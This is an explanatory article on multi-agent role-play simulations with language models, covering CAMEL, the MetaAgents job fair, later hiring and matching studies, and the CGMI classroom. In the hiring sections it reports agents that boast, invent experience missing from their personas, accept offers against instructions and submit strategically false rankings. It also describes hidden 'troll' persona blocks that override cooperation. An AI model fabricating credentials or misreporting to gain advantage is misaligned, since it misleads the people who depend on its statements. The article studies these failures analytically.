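# Role-play simulations of job fairs, classrooms and software teams with language-model agents

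## What these simulations are and how they are built

A role-play simulation with language-model agents is a program in which several copies of an AI language model play roles in a familiar setting and talk to one another. One copy may play a recruiter at a job fair while others play applicants. One may play a teacher in front of a class, or several may play the staff of a small software company, from chief executive to tester. A researcher writes the roles, sets the task and then reads what the agents wrote. This research grew quickly in 2023, soon after chat models such as ChatGPT became widely available.

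The language model at the centre is a program that continues text. It takes a passage (the prompt) and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece, based on the large body of writing its developers trained it on. By itself it remembers nothing from one prompt to the next. To make an agent, a programmer wraps the model in ordinary code. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness and defines the agent as model plus harness. The harness gives the model instructions, a memory and some way to speak or act. It runs the model in a loop, building each prompt, processing the answer, keeping track of what has happened so far and calling the model again.

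Playing a role usually takes no extra training. The common method, as Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, is to put a persona straight into the prompt. A persona is the written description of who the agent should be: name, job, skills, perhaps temperament. (Tseng and colleagues keep this apart from personalisation, where the description is of the human user and the model adapts to that person.)

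*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) offers an explanation of why a paragraph of description can be enough to define a character. Training gives the model a large stock of character types and story patterns, and a dialogue agent keeps playing whichever character the text so far has established. The opening prompt sets that character, but every later line adds to it, so a conversation partner can lead the agent, on purpose or by accident, into a very different role. This sensitivity to later lines probably explains much of what goes wrong in long simulations.

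### One turn, step by step

Li, Sun and Zhang (2023), in *MetaAgents*, printed the prompts behind their simulated job fair, and the one that produces conversation shows the usual recipe plainly. The harness assembles it from five pieces:

1. The persona. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a role and supplies a short biography. One reads: Yohan Henderson, skilled in software product management, two years' experience as a product manager, looking for work.
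2. The agent's memory, which holds its initial thoughts about the event, notes on earlier conversations and its past decisions.
3. The setting, in a single sentence that places the agent at a job fair and names its conversation partner.
4. The conversation so far.
5. The instruction: "What would you talk about?"

The model returns an utterance, which the harness adds to the transcript. The harness then builds the same kind of prompt for the partner, using the partner's own biography and memory. When the conversation ends, the harness prompts the model to summarise it and stores the summary in memory. Decisions use the same kind of prompt with a different last line. After the interviews, for example, a recruiting agent receives its biography, a description of its company, its stored notes and an instruction to list the people it wants, lay out a plan of work and give reasons, each under a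 set heading.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so designers must choose what an agent remembers. Li, Sun and Zhang contrast two methods. In Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents, a scoring rule ranked memories by recency, relevance and importance and passed on the top ones. At the job fair, where hiring depends on details from interviews, Li, Sun and Zhang feared that a summary alone would lose vital keywords, so they had the model record both the general theme and the important specifics. With either method, an agent bases its decision only on what was saved. Nothing in this basic loop checks what an agent says against its persona. If an applicant claims a skill that is not in its biography, the claim can enter the recruiter's memory as readily as a true one. Such a departure from the assigned persona is called persona drift.

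Other prompts use the same ingredients in a different order. One prompt in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025) has the agent play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The prompt starts with a personality description, followed by the earlier messages and moves and the running score, which is 0 to 5 after the partner proposed cooperation and then defected. The rules and the instruction to choose come last.

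By late 2026 designers were adding more parts to the prompt, though the principle had not changed. The four agents in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026), which cook together in a video-game kitchen, all receive the same base prompts: text that explains whether the game has begun, a prompt for choosing the next subgoal, and two prompts that govern when and how to speak. "Troll" agents also receive one hidden persona block, which overrides their cooperative behaviour. The researchers can therefore treat the persona as an experimental variable, holding the base prompts constant to see how adding the block affects a team.

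### Individuals, scenarios and societies

The survey *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts language-model simulations into three classes. Individual simulation imitates one person, such as a historical figure, or one type of person, such as a farmer, and involves no interaction between agents. Scenario simulation puts a small group of agents in one setting and gives them a goal. Society simulation studies what emerges from many interactions among a varied population, such as how opinions spread on a social network, and "does not aim to solve a task or problem".

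Simulations of job fairs, lessons and software teams are scenario simulations. Mou and colleagues divide a scenario into an environment, a set of roles, an organisation (who works with whom, and in which stages) and a form of communication. Their task-driven examples include two virtual classrooms and ChatDev, a simulated software company. In a task-driven simulation, the designers fix the setting, topic and goal before it starts. In an open-ended simulation, the agents have a world and perhaps personas, but no set topic or task.

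There is no sharp boundary between these simulations and society simulations, and Van Duijn and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree. The designers of an open-ended world still make choices that shape the outcome, and teams with tightly written roles regularly do things that nobody planned. The number of agents does not separate the two kinds either, since the survey's list of society simulations includes experiments with ten agents or fewer.

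### CAMEL and its four breakdowns

Task-oriented role-play between language models goes back to *CAMEL* (short for "Communicative Agents for 'Mind' Exploration"), a 2023 system from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. Li, Hammoud and colleagues asked whether a second model could replace the human who normally steers a chatbot through a task. In their design, an "AI user" agent gives instructions and an "AI assistant" agent carries them out.

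A person supplies a rough idea and two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is a stock-trading bot, the user is a stock trader, and the assistant is a Python programmer. A separate agent, the task specifier, narrows this to a bot that scans social media for positive and negative comments about a stock and trades accordingly. The trader agent then tells the programmer agent to install the necessary software libraries, the programmer agent replies with the commands, and the two continue exchanging instructions and replies.

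Write *I* for an instruction, *S* for a solution and *M* for the record of all completed pairs. With *U* as the user agent and *A* as the assistant, each round runs:

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

The user agent reads the record and issues a new instruction. The assistant reads the record and the instruction, then answers, and both messages are added to the record. Each call sends the whole record again, so the total amount of text processed grows with the square of the conversation's length.

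No human steps in after the start, so the opening prompts have to hold both agents in role. Much of their wording answers failures that the researchers had already seen in trials. They name four:

- Role flipping: the agents swap parts, typically when the assistant begins to give instructions. Both prompts therefore contain the line "Never flip roles!", and the assistant's adds "Never instruct me!"
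- Repeated instructions: the assistant hands the instruction back in place of an answer, without any swap of roles.
- Empty replies ("flake replies" in the paper): the assistant promises that it "will" do something and stops there. The prompt counters this by requiring every answer to begin with the word "Solution" and to be specific.
- Endless loops: the agents thank each other or say goodbye over and over. In some transcripts they even remark on the loop and still fail to leave it. The remedy is a completion marker, a fixed word that the user agent must write once it considers the task done.

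Instructions alone were not enough, so Li, Hammoud and colleagues added rules in code that end a conversation. It stops when the completion marker appears, when the user agent has given no instruction for three rounds, when the assistant issues an instruction, when either agent reaches the model's text limit, or after 40 messages. The second and third rules are meant to catch agents that have stopped keeping to their roles.

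The team then used the system to generate 25,000 conversations from 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and ten tasks for each pairing, all proposed by a model. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) searched this collection for role flipping. It rarely occurred within the first six messages, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole set. In one example, an actor is supposed to help an accountant prepare financial reports. The accountant is supposed to give the orders, but by the ninth message is offering a "solution" and promising to enter the expenses, and the actor replies by asking for the next request.

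The averages do not show that length causes flipping, because a longer conversation offers more chances to flip and a muddled one may run long because it is muddled. The low rate of flipping in the first six messages is better evidence that the opening prompt's influence weakens over time. Das and colleagues also ran 500 conversations for each occupation that the user agent played, and found up to a tenfold difference in flipping rates between occupations that differences in length did not explain. They suspect that the model handled some occupations worse than others. Another possible cause is the "assistant" role that developers build into chat models, which Mou and colleagues note makes it hard to prompt a model into other characters. An accountant that lapses into offering solutions looks very much like a model returning to that role. All these conversations came from gpt-3.5-turbo, an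 OpenAI model long since outclassed, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, though the definitions of the breakdowns remain more useful.

### Three purposes that papers often mix

Some researchers build these simulations to produce a program or a plan, and use roles to improve the result. Others want to model people, using agents in place of human subjects where real experiments would be expensive, slow or ethically awkward. Still others study the agents themselves, to learn how they cooperate, mislead one another or fall out of role. A single paper often has more than one of these aims. *CAMEL* presents its system both as a better way to solve tasks and as a source of data on how agents behave. *MetaAgents* discusses mimicking human social behaviour and possible uses in human resource management, and also measures the agents' abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*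 (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) puts collaborative task solving and the study of emergent social behaviour in one category.

The mixing matters because each aim calls for different evidence. A claim about people needs a comparison with people. A claim about agents needs controlled changes to their prompts, models or partners, as in the kitchen with hidden trolls. A claim about useful work needs a comparison with a simpler method given the same resources, and the early evidence for such claims is weaker than it looks. On a sample of 100 tasks, human judges preferred the CAMEL agents' solution in 76.3% of 453 votes and a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo in 10.4%, and the rest were draws. But GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed the agents' conversation into a finished solution, while the single answer was not edited this way, so some of the margin may be due to GPT-4. The agents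 also used far more computing than a single call does.

Van Duijn and colleagues raise the same problem for the field as a whole. When a group of agents beats a single model, the cause may be the collaboration, the protocol, the careful prompts that came with the roles, or just the extra computing. They also warn that words like "teamwork" and "discussion" carry human meanings that may not apply to the simulation.

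### What the designer fixes in advance

Whatever the purpose, the designer of a task-oriented simulation settles five things before the first agent speaks.

| Fixed in advance | What it settles | The choice in CAMEL |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What the agents talk about and work towards | One task, which the task specifier makes concrete |
| Roles | Who the agents are and what each may do | An instructing user and an assistant, each with an occupation |
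| Speaking order | Who speaks or acts next | Strict alternation, with the user agent first |
| Success criterion | What counts as a good run | Human judges and GPT-4 prefer the result to a single model's answer |
| Stopping rule | What ends a conversation or a phase | The completion marker, two checks for lost roles, two limits on length |

Two agents can take turns, but a class of pupils or a team of engineers needs a controller, a program or hidden agent that decides who goes next. The controller's decisions can shape a transcript as much as any persona. In some of the systems that Mou and colleagues survey, the speaking order never changes, while in others the agents recruit new members or reorganise as they go.

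A simulation's stopping rule is easy to confuse with its success criterion. CAMEL's completion marker shows only that the user agent has declared the task solved, so Li, Hammoud and colleagues needed outside judges to assess the quality of the solution.

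## Hiring: interviews, selection and matching between agents

Agents at the *MetaAgents* job fair put together their own team, whereas most simulations start with one set by the designer. Li and colleagues tested whether language models could build a team from scratch by finding out in conversation who can do what, hiring the right people and giving each of them a suitable job. The study first appeared in 2023 and was formally published in 2025. All its agents run on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model also used in the CAMEL conversations.

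### Four versions of a job fair

Every run follows the same order:

1. Each agent writes down its first thoughts about the fair. Job seekers then read a short description of each company and choose where to interview.
2. Recruiter and seeker talk, and the recruiter stores notes on the conversation.
3. After the last interview, the recruiter lists the people it wants, lays out the team's workflow from first step to last and assigns recruits to the steps.
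4. Each seeker with an offer accepts or declines it. The prompt tells the seeker to answer "No" if its expertise does not fit the company.

Li and colleagues ran four versions of the fair, 50 times each.

| Scenario | Recruiters | Seekers | What is new | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (software) | 4 | Every seeker suits the team | 64% |
| 2 | 1 (software) | 5 | A first-year finance student joins, with no relevant skills | 48% |
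| 3 | 3 (software, data analysis, advertising posters) | 10 | Each seeker interviews with one company | 12% |
| 4 | 3 (the same) | 10 | Each seeker may interview with up to three companies | Almost none |

Li and colleagues say in one place that Scenario 4 has a single recruiter. This is almost certainly an error, because they say elsewhere that it has the same agents as Scenario 3, and they report workflows for three teams.

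To score the runs they needed a right answer for each company, and they took it from standard practice. The software team designs, codes, tests and documents, and needs a product manager, a programmer, a tester and an interface designer. The data analysis team collects and cleans data, builds a model and evaluates it, with a data engineer and a data scientist. The advertising team writes a brief, then the copy, then designs the poster, with a specialist for each step. A run has to pass four tests:

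- Company choice: every seeker picks the company that suits its skills.
- Identification: the recruiter's list has the right people on it and nobody else.
- Workflow: the recruiter's plan has the standard steps in the standard order. The researchers judged this by hand because the wording varies, and they accepted "programming", for instance, as coding.
- Assignment: every step has someone qualified to do it.

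The first three success rates correspond to 32, 24 and 6 successful runs out of 50. A gap as wide as 32 to 24 could arise by chance about one time in ten, so the success rates alone are weak evidence that the finance student did harm. The identification scores are stronger evidence. Recruiters listed exactly the right people in 36 runs of Scenario 1 and 25 of Scenario 2, a gap that would arise by chance only about one time in forty. They listed the wrong people in 25 of the 26 runs that failed in Scenario 2.

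Most of the recruiters' work plans matched the standard, including 96% of those in Scenarios 1 and 2. At the two larger fairs, the software and advertising recruiters' plans were right between 86% and 96% of the time, while the data analysis recruiter's were right 81% and then 68% of the time. In a typical plan, the software recruiter Tyler Zeller covered the four standard stages in five steps, from brainstorming through prototyping, development and testing to a user manual. Planning was the part of the job the recruiters did best, and the only part that required no information from the interviews. Li and colleagues had expected good results because such workflows are well established and probably appear in the model's training data.

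### Choosing where to apply

When only one company attends the fair, every seeker passes the test of company choice by default. This includes the finance student, who arguably should have stayed away, but the prompt gives seekers no option to decline. The test is informative only in Scenarios 3 and 4. All the seekers chose well in 44% of runs when each could pick one company, and in 56% when each could pick up to three. Li and colleagues call this surprisingly low and conclude that the agents fail to match their own skills to the companies.

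That is too harsh on the individual agents, because one bad choice among ten spoils the run. Suppose that each seeker chooses well with the same probability *p*, and that the ten choices are independent of one another. Then:

p¹⁰ = 0.44, so p = 0.44^(1/10) ≈ 0.92

Each seeker is right about 92% of the time, and the same calculation gives 94% for Scenario 4. At the 92% rate, a fair with twenty seekers would pass in only 19% of runs because all twenty would have to be right, even though each agent is as accurate as before.

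The assumption of independence is doubtful because every run gives the same ten biographies to the same model, so one awkward biography could make most runs fail. If one seeker chose wrongly in 56% of runs and the other nine never did, the score would also be 44%, and the average seeker would be right 94% of the time. Without figures for each seeker, we can't tell which explanation is correct, but under either one the typical agent picked the right company.

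The recruiters' identification scores were 55% in Scenario 3 and 3.6% in Scenario 4. Li and colleagues seem to have counted only the runs in which every seeker had chosen well, which would be 22 runs in Scenario 3 and 28 in Scenario 4. A score of 3.6% matches 1 run out of 28, but no whole number of runs out of 50. If all three recruiters had to get their lists right for a run to count, 55% fits a rate of about 82% per recruiter, again assuming independence. That is no worse than the 72% of the lone recruiter in Scenario 1. The 3.6% fits a rate of only 33% per recruiter, so the recruiters did perform worse in Scenario 4.

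### Boasting at interviews

In Scenario 4, job seekers can now apply to more than one company. A copywriter may interview at the software company as well as the advertising company, and the software recruiter has to reject the copywriter. Recruiters seldom did so. In Scenario 2, they hired an unsuitable candidate slightly more often than they left out a suitable one, and in Scenario 4, unsuitable hires made up most of their mistakes.

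The transcripts suggest that one reason is that unsuitable candidates admit their background does not match, then emphasize anything that might seem relevant. Benjamin Williams, the finance student, tells the software recruiter, "While my major is in Finance, I do have some experience". The agent then mentions several computer science courses and projects that involved coding, but its biography describes a first-year finance undergraduate and lists no such courses.

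Qualified candidates did the same. The biography of one agent, George Holloway, lists five years in software testing and quality assessment. When Zeller asks about interface design, Holloway replies that it is not a main area of expertise but reports some experience from projects with designers. Zeller then assigns Holloway to the design stage. Li and colleagues call putting a capable recruit in the wrong job "misplacement" and compare it to the skills mismatch that economists study in human labour markets. In Scenario 1, recruiters hired the right four people in 36 runs and gave all four suitable work in 32.

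The last safeguard also failed, because unsuitable seekers accepted offers most of the time even though the prompt told them to decline any that did not fit their expertise.

Li and colleagues describe the agents as not always honest, and acknowledge that the word is anthropomorphic. A simpler explanation is that the biographies are a few lines long and any interview will go beyond them, so the model makes up experience when the recruiter asks for it. Yohan Henderson, the product manager who does suit the team, tells Zeller about doing market research and gathering customer feedback, neither of which is in his biography. The finance student's coding projects probably come about in the same way. Only Henderson's inventions happen to fit the part, but the biography lists only what an agent can do, so little in the prompt indicates what it cannot do.

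Li and colleagues report boasting as a frequent pattern and print two examples, but they give no count, so it is hard to judge how much of the failure comes from it. Boasting cannot explain the 14 runs of Scenario 1 in which the recruiter had four suitable candidates and still produced the wrong list.

Three later studies test parts of the job fair with models from 2025. They examine how a recruiter weighs what candidates say, how well agents judge their own chances, and how well groups of agents pair up. None of them measures how often job-seeking agents claim skills that their personas lack, so the evidence on this still comes from GPT-3.5. They also don't retest whether recruiters give their hires the right jobs.

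### A recruiter with a scoresheet

The recruiters at the fair reviewed their notes once, at the end, and named the people they wanted. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) divides the work between two GPT-5 agents, an interviewer that asks the questions and a judge that keeps a scoresheet of the qualities the job needs, such as programming ability or autonomy. For each quality, the judge estimates the probability that the applicant's level is low, medium or high. It sets these probabilities from the applicant's résumé, revises them after every answer and writes down its reasons.

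To test the judge, Stuart and colleagues collected 30 real résumés from graphic designers, salespeople and machine learning engineers, and added prepared exchanges to them. Some answers contain evidence and should raise the matching probability. In others, the applicant only boasts, repeats an earlier point or goes off topic, so the probability should not change. The team ran 60 tests of each kind and counted any shift of more than 0.04 as a change.

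A judge that could see its own previous scores passed all of the boasting tests, while one that scored the applicant from scratch after each answer passed 2%. The second judge did no better with irrelevant answers (2%) or repeated ones (0%), so its scores apparently change whatever the applicant says, not just when the applicant boasts. Showing the judge its previous scores fixed this by letting it assess what the new answer had added.

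These tests cover only the milder kind of boasting, self-praise without new evidence. Benjamin Williams's coding projects would be evidence if they were real, but the judge cannot check whether they are. When an answer contained evidence of high ability, the judge correctly raised its score in 97% of tests, and convincing made-up evidence would presumably have the same effect.

Stuart and colleagues then ran 180 complete interviews of 12 questions each with simulated applicants. They paired each résumé with six ability profiles, which the judge could not see. By the end of the interview, the judge's scores matched the right profile in 76.1% of cases. From the résumé alone, they matched it in 16.7% of cases, the same as guessing, because each résumé appeared once with every profile. The gain shows that the judge learned about the applicants' abilities from the interviews.

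However, the applicants in these interviews were told to answer only the question and volunteer nothing, and a second model edited each reply to remove claims above the assigned level of ability. The researchers thought this editor was necessary, which suggests that applicants running on GPT-5 may also overstate their ability, though the researchers give no rate. So a recruiter running on a newer model can assess a candidate fairly well when the candidate stays in role, but it is still unclear whether it can do so in the harder case where the applicant invents a past.

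### A market with reputations

Employers who can't trust interviews can judge candidates by their record instead. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a labour market that works this way, with no interviews. The researchers first described the market, called AI-Work, in December 2025 and modelled it on freelance platforms such as Upwork. For each type of task, an agent has a skill level between 0 and 1, which nobody can see, including the agent, and a reputation that everybody can see.

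In every round an agent either bids or trains. To bid, it submits a list of jobs in order of preference, with a price for each. To train, it gives up a round's income and closes a tenth of the gap between its present skill and perfect skill. The platform scores each bidder for a job by the formula

score ∝ q^0.6 × x^(−0.4)

where *q* is the agent's reputation and *x* is its price as a fraction of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for the full budget scores 0.87. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for 60% of the budget scores 0.90 and ranks higher, so a low price can make up for a weaker record. The platform adds some random noise, to stand for the whims of clients, and ranks the bidders.

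It then assigns the jobs by deferred acceptance, a procedure the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job goes first to the agent at the top of its ranking. An agent provisionally keeps the jobs it likes best, up to a limit of three in the main comparison, and turns down the others, which move on to the next agent in their rankings. The procedure stops when no agent turns anything down.

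In the main experiments no agent actually performs the work. The program draws a quality score *y*, between 0 and 1, from the agent's hidden skill, and uses it to update two running totals, *r* for good evidence and *s* for bad:

r ← λr + y

s ← λs + (1 − y)

reputation = (r + Wa) / (r + s + W)

The factor λ is below 1, so older results count for less. With λ at 0.85, a value from the paper's validation runs, a result loses half its weight after four or five newer ones. The term *a* is the community's average reputation, and *W* sets how much it counts. A newcomer starts at *a*. If *a* is 0.5 and *W* is 1, one perfect job raises the newcomer to 0.75. Benchmark tests also update an agent's public reputation. An agent takes one in the relevant type of task when it trains or learns from a failed bid. An unskilled newcomer is therefore rated as average only until its first results come in.

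Chiu and colleagues put eight language models and two simple programs into this market and ran it ten times, for 100 rounds each. The table shows four of the models and both programs. Specialist follows a fixed order of tasks and sets its price at 90% of the budget. Greedy targets the jobs with the largest budgets and sets its price at 80%.

| Agent | Market share | Average winning price (share of budget) | Bids won | Rounds spent training |
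|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | 0.55 | 92.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 0.74 | 58.9% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 0.73 | 52.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | 0.86 | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Specialist | 7.1% | 0.91 | 33.7% | 20.8% |
| Greedy | 5.2% | 0.80 | 21.9% | 11.1% |

Seven of the eight models beat both programs. Llama 4 Maverick lost to both, which Chiu and colleagues attribute to its failure to bid and train consistently from round to round. GPT-OSS-120B, a model with freely downloadable weights, took the largest share by undercutting everyone.

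The platform's rules changed what the agents did. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another, and across a range of settings the average winning price fell from 0.71 of the budget to 0.61. They also tended to train less, though this effect was less steady. When pay depended on the quality of the work, a measure of client satisfaction rose from 0.31 to 0.66. (Under the flat fee, a poor job cost an agent some reputation but no money.)

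This market retests one of the weaknesses from 2023, the seekers' judgement of where they can succeed. The test is harder because the job fair agents had their skills listed in their prompts, while these agents have to infer them from their results, for instance by noticing that they keep losing bids that their reputation should have won. Chiu and colleagues found that models did reason in this way, but inconsistently, falling back on general rules of thumb in some rounds. They then wrote a longer prompt that told the agent to assess its own competitiveness, study its rivals and plan several rounds ahead. In 25 markets of 16 agents, all running on GPT-5, agents with this prompt took an average share of 14.3%, against 9.7% for agents simply told to reason step by step.

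A further experiment removed parts of the prompt. Variants with the self-assessment part averaged a 14.8% market share, compared with 10.2% for variants without it, a larger difference than either of the other two parts made. Market shares add up to a fixed total, so these gains came from competitors and would shrink if every agent had the same prompt. Still, if GPT-5 had already been judging itself as well as it could, a reminder to do so should not have helped this much. This seems to be a milder form of the seekers' weakness from 2023, or at least a similar one.

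In AI-Work, a bid contains only a price and a formula makes the selection, so workers cannot boast and recruiters cannot be gullible. Chiu and colleagues also leave out faked feedback and collusion, which a dishonest worker would use to deceive a reputation system.

### Matching by rule

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, June 2026) isolates the problem of forming pairs when agents already know their preferences and report them truthfully. Five job seekers face five companies with one vacancy each. Every agent receives a complete ranking of the other side and can see everyone else's rankings, so no one needs interviews to find out who is good.

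Hoshino and colleagues compared free negotiation with five formal rules from economics. There were two kinds of negotiation, each lasting up to 30 rounds. In the passive kind, the program pairs seekers and companies at random in each round, and the seeker can talk, apply or withdraw. In the active kind, seekers choose whom to approach. Under the formal rules the seekers do not negotiate at all. Each submits a ranking of the companies, true or false, and a program works out the result:

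- Deferred acceptance works as in AI-Work, but here the seekers do the applying. Each applies to its first choice. A company provisionally holds the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice.
- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance runs the same procedure and then looks for applicants who held a place for a while, caused someone else's rejection and later lost the place anyway. It strikes that company from their lists and starts again.
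- The Boston rule, which takes its name from the city's old system of school admissions, resembles deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final.
- Random serial dictatorship puts the seekers in random order and lets each take its favourite among the companies left.
- In top trading cycles, every seeker points to its favourite company and every company to its favourite seeker. Somewhere the pointing must form a closed loop. Each seeker in the loop gets the company it points to, and the rest begin again.

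Economists judge such rules by three properties. A result is stable if nobody would rather be unmatched and no seeker and company would both prefer each other to their partners. Hoshino and colleagues call a result efficient if no other arrangement would make one seeker better off without making another worse off. A rule is strategy-proof if a seeker can never gain by submitting a false ranking. Deferred acceptance is stable and strategy-proof but not always efficient. Serial dictatorship and top trading cycles are strategy-proof and efficient but not always stable. The Boston rule rewards false rankings, and the efficiency-adjusted rule sometimes does.

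In one set of rankings that Hoshino and colleagues include in their prompts, seekers A, C, D and E all rank company D first, and seeker B ranks company E first. Under deferred acceptance, company D holds seeker D and rejects the other three, who apply to their second choices. Seeker E applies to company E, which drops seeker B because it prefers seeker E. Seeker B then applies to company A, is rejected, and ends up at company B, which completes a stable matching.

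Under the Boston rule, company E has permanently accepted seeker B before seeker E applies. Company C is also filled, so seeker E ends up with its fourth choice. If seeker E had falsely ranked company E first, it would have won a place there, its true second choice.

The researchers tried all seven arrangements with two models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), five sets of rankings and three settings: a job market, high school admissions and nursery places. They ran each combination 100 times. Deferred acceptance gave a stable result in at least 86% of trials in every combination. Passive negotiation never exceeded 60%, and active negotiation mostly stayed below 70%, though it reached 99% or 100% in three combinations. Efficiency followed the same pattern, with at least 99% for serial dictatorship and at most 46% for passive negotiation.

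So newer models also have difficulty sorting out a crowded fair, even when skills are not a factor. The set-up may explain some of this. Pairing is random, so getting a good match depends partly on luck. The prompts for passive negotiation also advise both sides to "consider compromising" when the partner is low on their list, which encourages matches that one side later regrets. Active negotiation sometimes produced much better results, which also suggests that the format matters as well as the agents' ability.

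Agents were more truthful than people under the formal rules. Given the same instructions and two sets of rankings from an earlier experiment with human subjects, agents submitted their true ranking 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the figures were 87% for agents and about 70% for people. Unlike people, agents were more truthful under deferred acceptance, the only one of the two rules that is strategy-proof.

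Part of the explanation may be that the models knew the theory. In their recorded reasoning, they sometimes named the rule or its best strategy, though the prompts had mentioned neither. Similarly, the recruiters at the job fair did well on standard workflows, which the model could have learned from books.

Agents often submitted false rankings under the Boston rule, and often gained by it. Their false rankings tended to backfire under the efficiency-adjusted rule. Gemini was truthful only about 70% to 90% of the time under top trading cycles, even though no false ranking can help under that rule. The latter two rules are complicated to follow, and Hoshino and colleagues suspect that the agents either misunderstood them or reasoned too cleverly. They ran GPT-5.2 with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so a stronger configuration might do better.

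None of this bears directly on the finance student, because the agent only has to report preferences it can copy from its prompt. A seeker who ranks the companies honestly may still invent a career at the interview. The closest result is that, with the same rankings and rules, agents were less truthful as job seekers than as students or parents, by about four percentage points on average. The drop was most visible in GPT-5.2. Hoshino and colleagues do not establish why. Text about job hunting is full of advice on presenting oneself to advantage, and a model trained on such text might well behave more strategically when it sees the word "job". That would also fit the boasting of 2023, but neither study tests this explanation.

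## Classrooms: deciding who speaks and keeping the lesson on course

Unlike a job interview, a lesson has no natural order of speakers. A teacher's question may get five answers or none, and a pupil may interrupt at any point. A simulated lesson therefore needs a controller to decide who speaks, as well as a way to move from the first topic to the last without the discussion going off topic. Two systems from Chinese universities, CGMI and SimClass, do both without writing the dialogue in advance.

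CGMI and SimClass have different aims. Everyone in a CGMI lesson is an agent, and its designers want the lesson to resemble a real one. *LLM Agents for Education*, a survey by Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes the intended use, in which a teacher tries out a method on simulated pupils to see how different kinds of pupil might react. SimClass places one human student in a class of agents and is meant to teach that student.

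### CGMI: five pupils and a supervisor

In *CGMI* (Configurable General Multi-Agent Interaction), Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) simulated three mathematics lessons on quadratic equations. One agent plays the teacher, Mrs. Smith. Five others play the students: Emily, who is gifted at art; John, an athlete; Ryan, who is sociable; Samantha, an introverted thinker; and Ying Zheng, who loves studying. Helper agents run the lesson from outside. All the agents use gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, a version of the job fair's model that can read more text at once.

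A lesson proceeds as follows:

1. The user supplies a topic. An assistant agent turns it into a teaching plan and sends the plan to Mrs. Smith and to a supervisor agent.
2. Mrs. Smith divides the plan into stages.
3. Before any character speaks, a consistency checker tests whether the agent still remembers its personality.
4. When Mrs. Smith puts a question to the whole class, a helper scores each pupil's willingness to answer, and the supervisor picks someone.
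5. The supervisor compares the conversation with the plan and decides whether to stay in the current stage, start the next one or end the lesson.

The supervisor's decision has a simple form:

signal(t) = supervisor(plan + stages + state of the class at time t)

The plus signs join pieces of text into one prompt. The formula gives the lesson an outline but doesn't set how long each stage lasts or who speaks in it.

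Shi and colleagues noticed that models forget their characters in long conversations, much as the CAMEL agents slipped out of their roles. To counter this, they first gave each character a more detailed persona, using a personality tree based on a standard questionnaire about the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Each trait has five narrower items, scored from 1 to 5, and the trait's score is their sum. The program works through the tree branch by branch, giving the agent each description and score.

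Samantha's item scores for her first trait, evidently extraversion, are 1, 1, 5, 1 and 5, which add up to 13. The two 5s presumably belong to reverse-worded items, such as being quiet. If so, the sum is misleading because it puts a pupil who is as withdrawn as the scale allows near the midpoint of 15, and her withdrawal is visible only in the separate item scores.

The checker tests an agent's memory by picking a few traits at random and asking about them. If the agent answers correctly, the checker asks about a few items under those traits. If the agent makes a mistake at either step, the checker restates the true values of everything it picked. Testing a random sample saves space in the prompt, but a correct answer shows only that the agent can recall its scores. The agent playing Samantha could pass the test and still chatter through the lesson. Shi and colleagues don't report how often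 agents failed, or whether the reminders kept them in character.

Mrs. Smith can also adjust her teaching as she goes. The harness has the model summarise recent events twice, once for the content of the lesson and once for the teaching steps. It then combines each summary with a library of teaching techniques, producing a reflection from the first and a plan from the second. Mrs. Smith's next words draw on both. In the first lesson Emily says, "I'm really nervous about this lesson on quadratic equations." The reflection mentions her nerves, the plan includes games to make the subject less daunting, and in the second lesson Mrs. Smith is glad that Emily no longer fears mathematics.

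The willingness scores are CGMI's substitute for raised hands. When Mrs. Smith asks for the general form of a quadratic function, Emily scores 5, Ryan and Ying Zheng 4, John 3 and Samantha 2. Shi and colleagues compared this method with random selection over a complete lesson:

| Pupil | Times chosen by willingness | Times chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | 9 | 3 |
| Ying Zheng | 8 | 8 |
| Ryan | 6 | 4 |
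| John | 4 | 7 |
| Samantha | 1 | 6 |

They consider the willingness method more realistic because Emily is expressive and Samantha is shy. That makes sense for Samantha, but less so for Emily. Her biography describes an expressive artist, but her agent is the keenest to answer even though it keeps saying it is anxious about quadratic equations. The sample is also small. If all 28 choices were independent and random, the counts would be at least as uneven as the willingness method's about one time in eight.

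Samantha was quiet because a separate controller predicted from her persona that she would rarely volunteer, so the agent playing her seldom got the chance to speak or hold back. Her silence is therefore evidence about the controller rather than about how an introverted agent behaves.

Shi and colleagues also ran an ablation comparing a lesson with personalities to one without. Without personalities, the five pupils all sounded alike, often opening with "I'm excited". This uniform cheerfulness is about what one would expect from a chat model with no character to play. With personalities, Ryan suggested discussing things with classmates, Ying Zheng expressed a passion for learning, and Emily was still unsure about quadratic equations well into the lesson.

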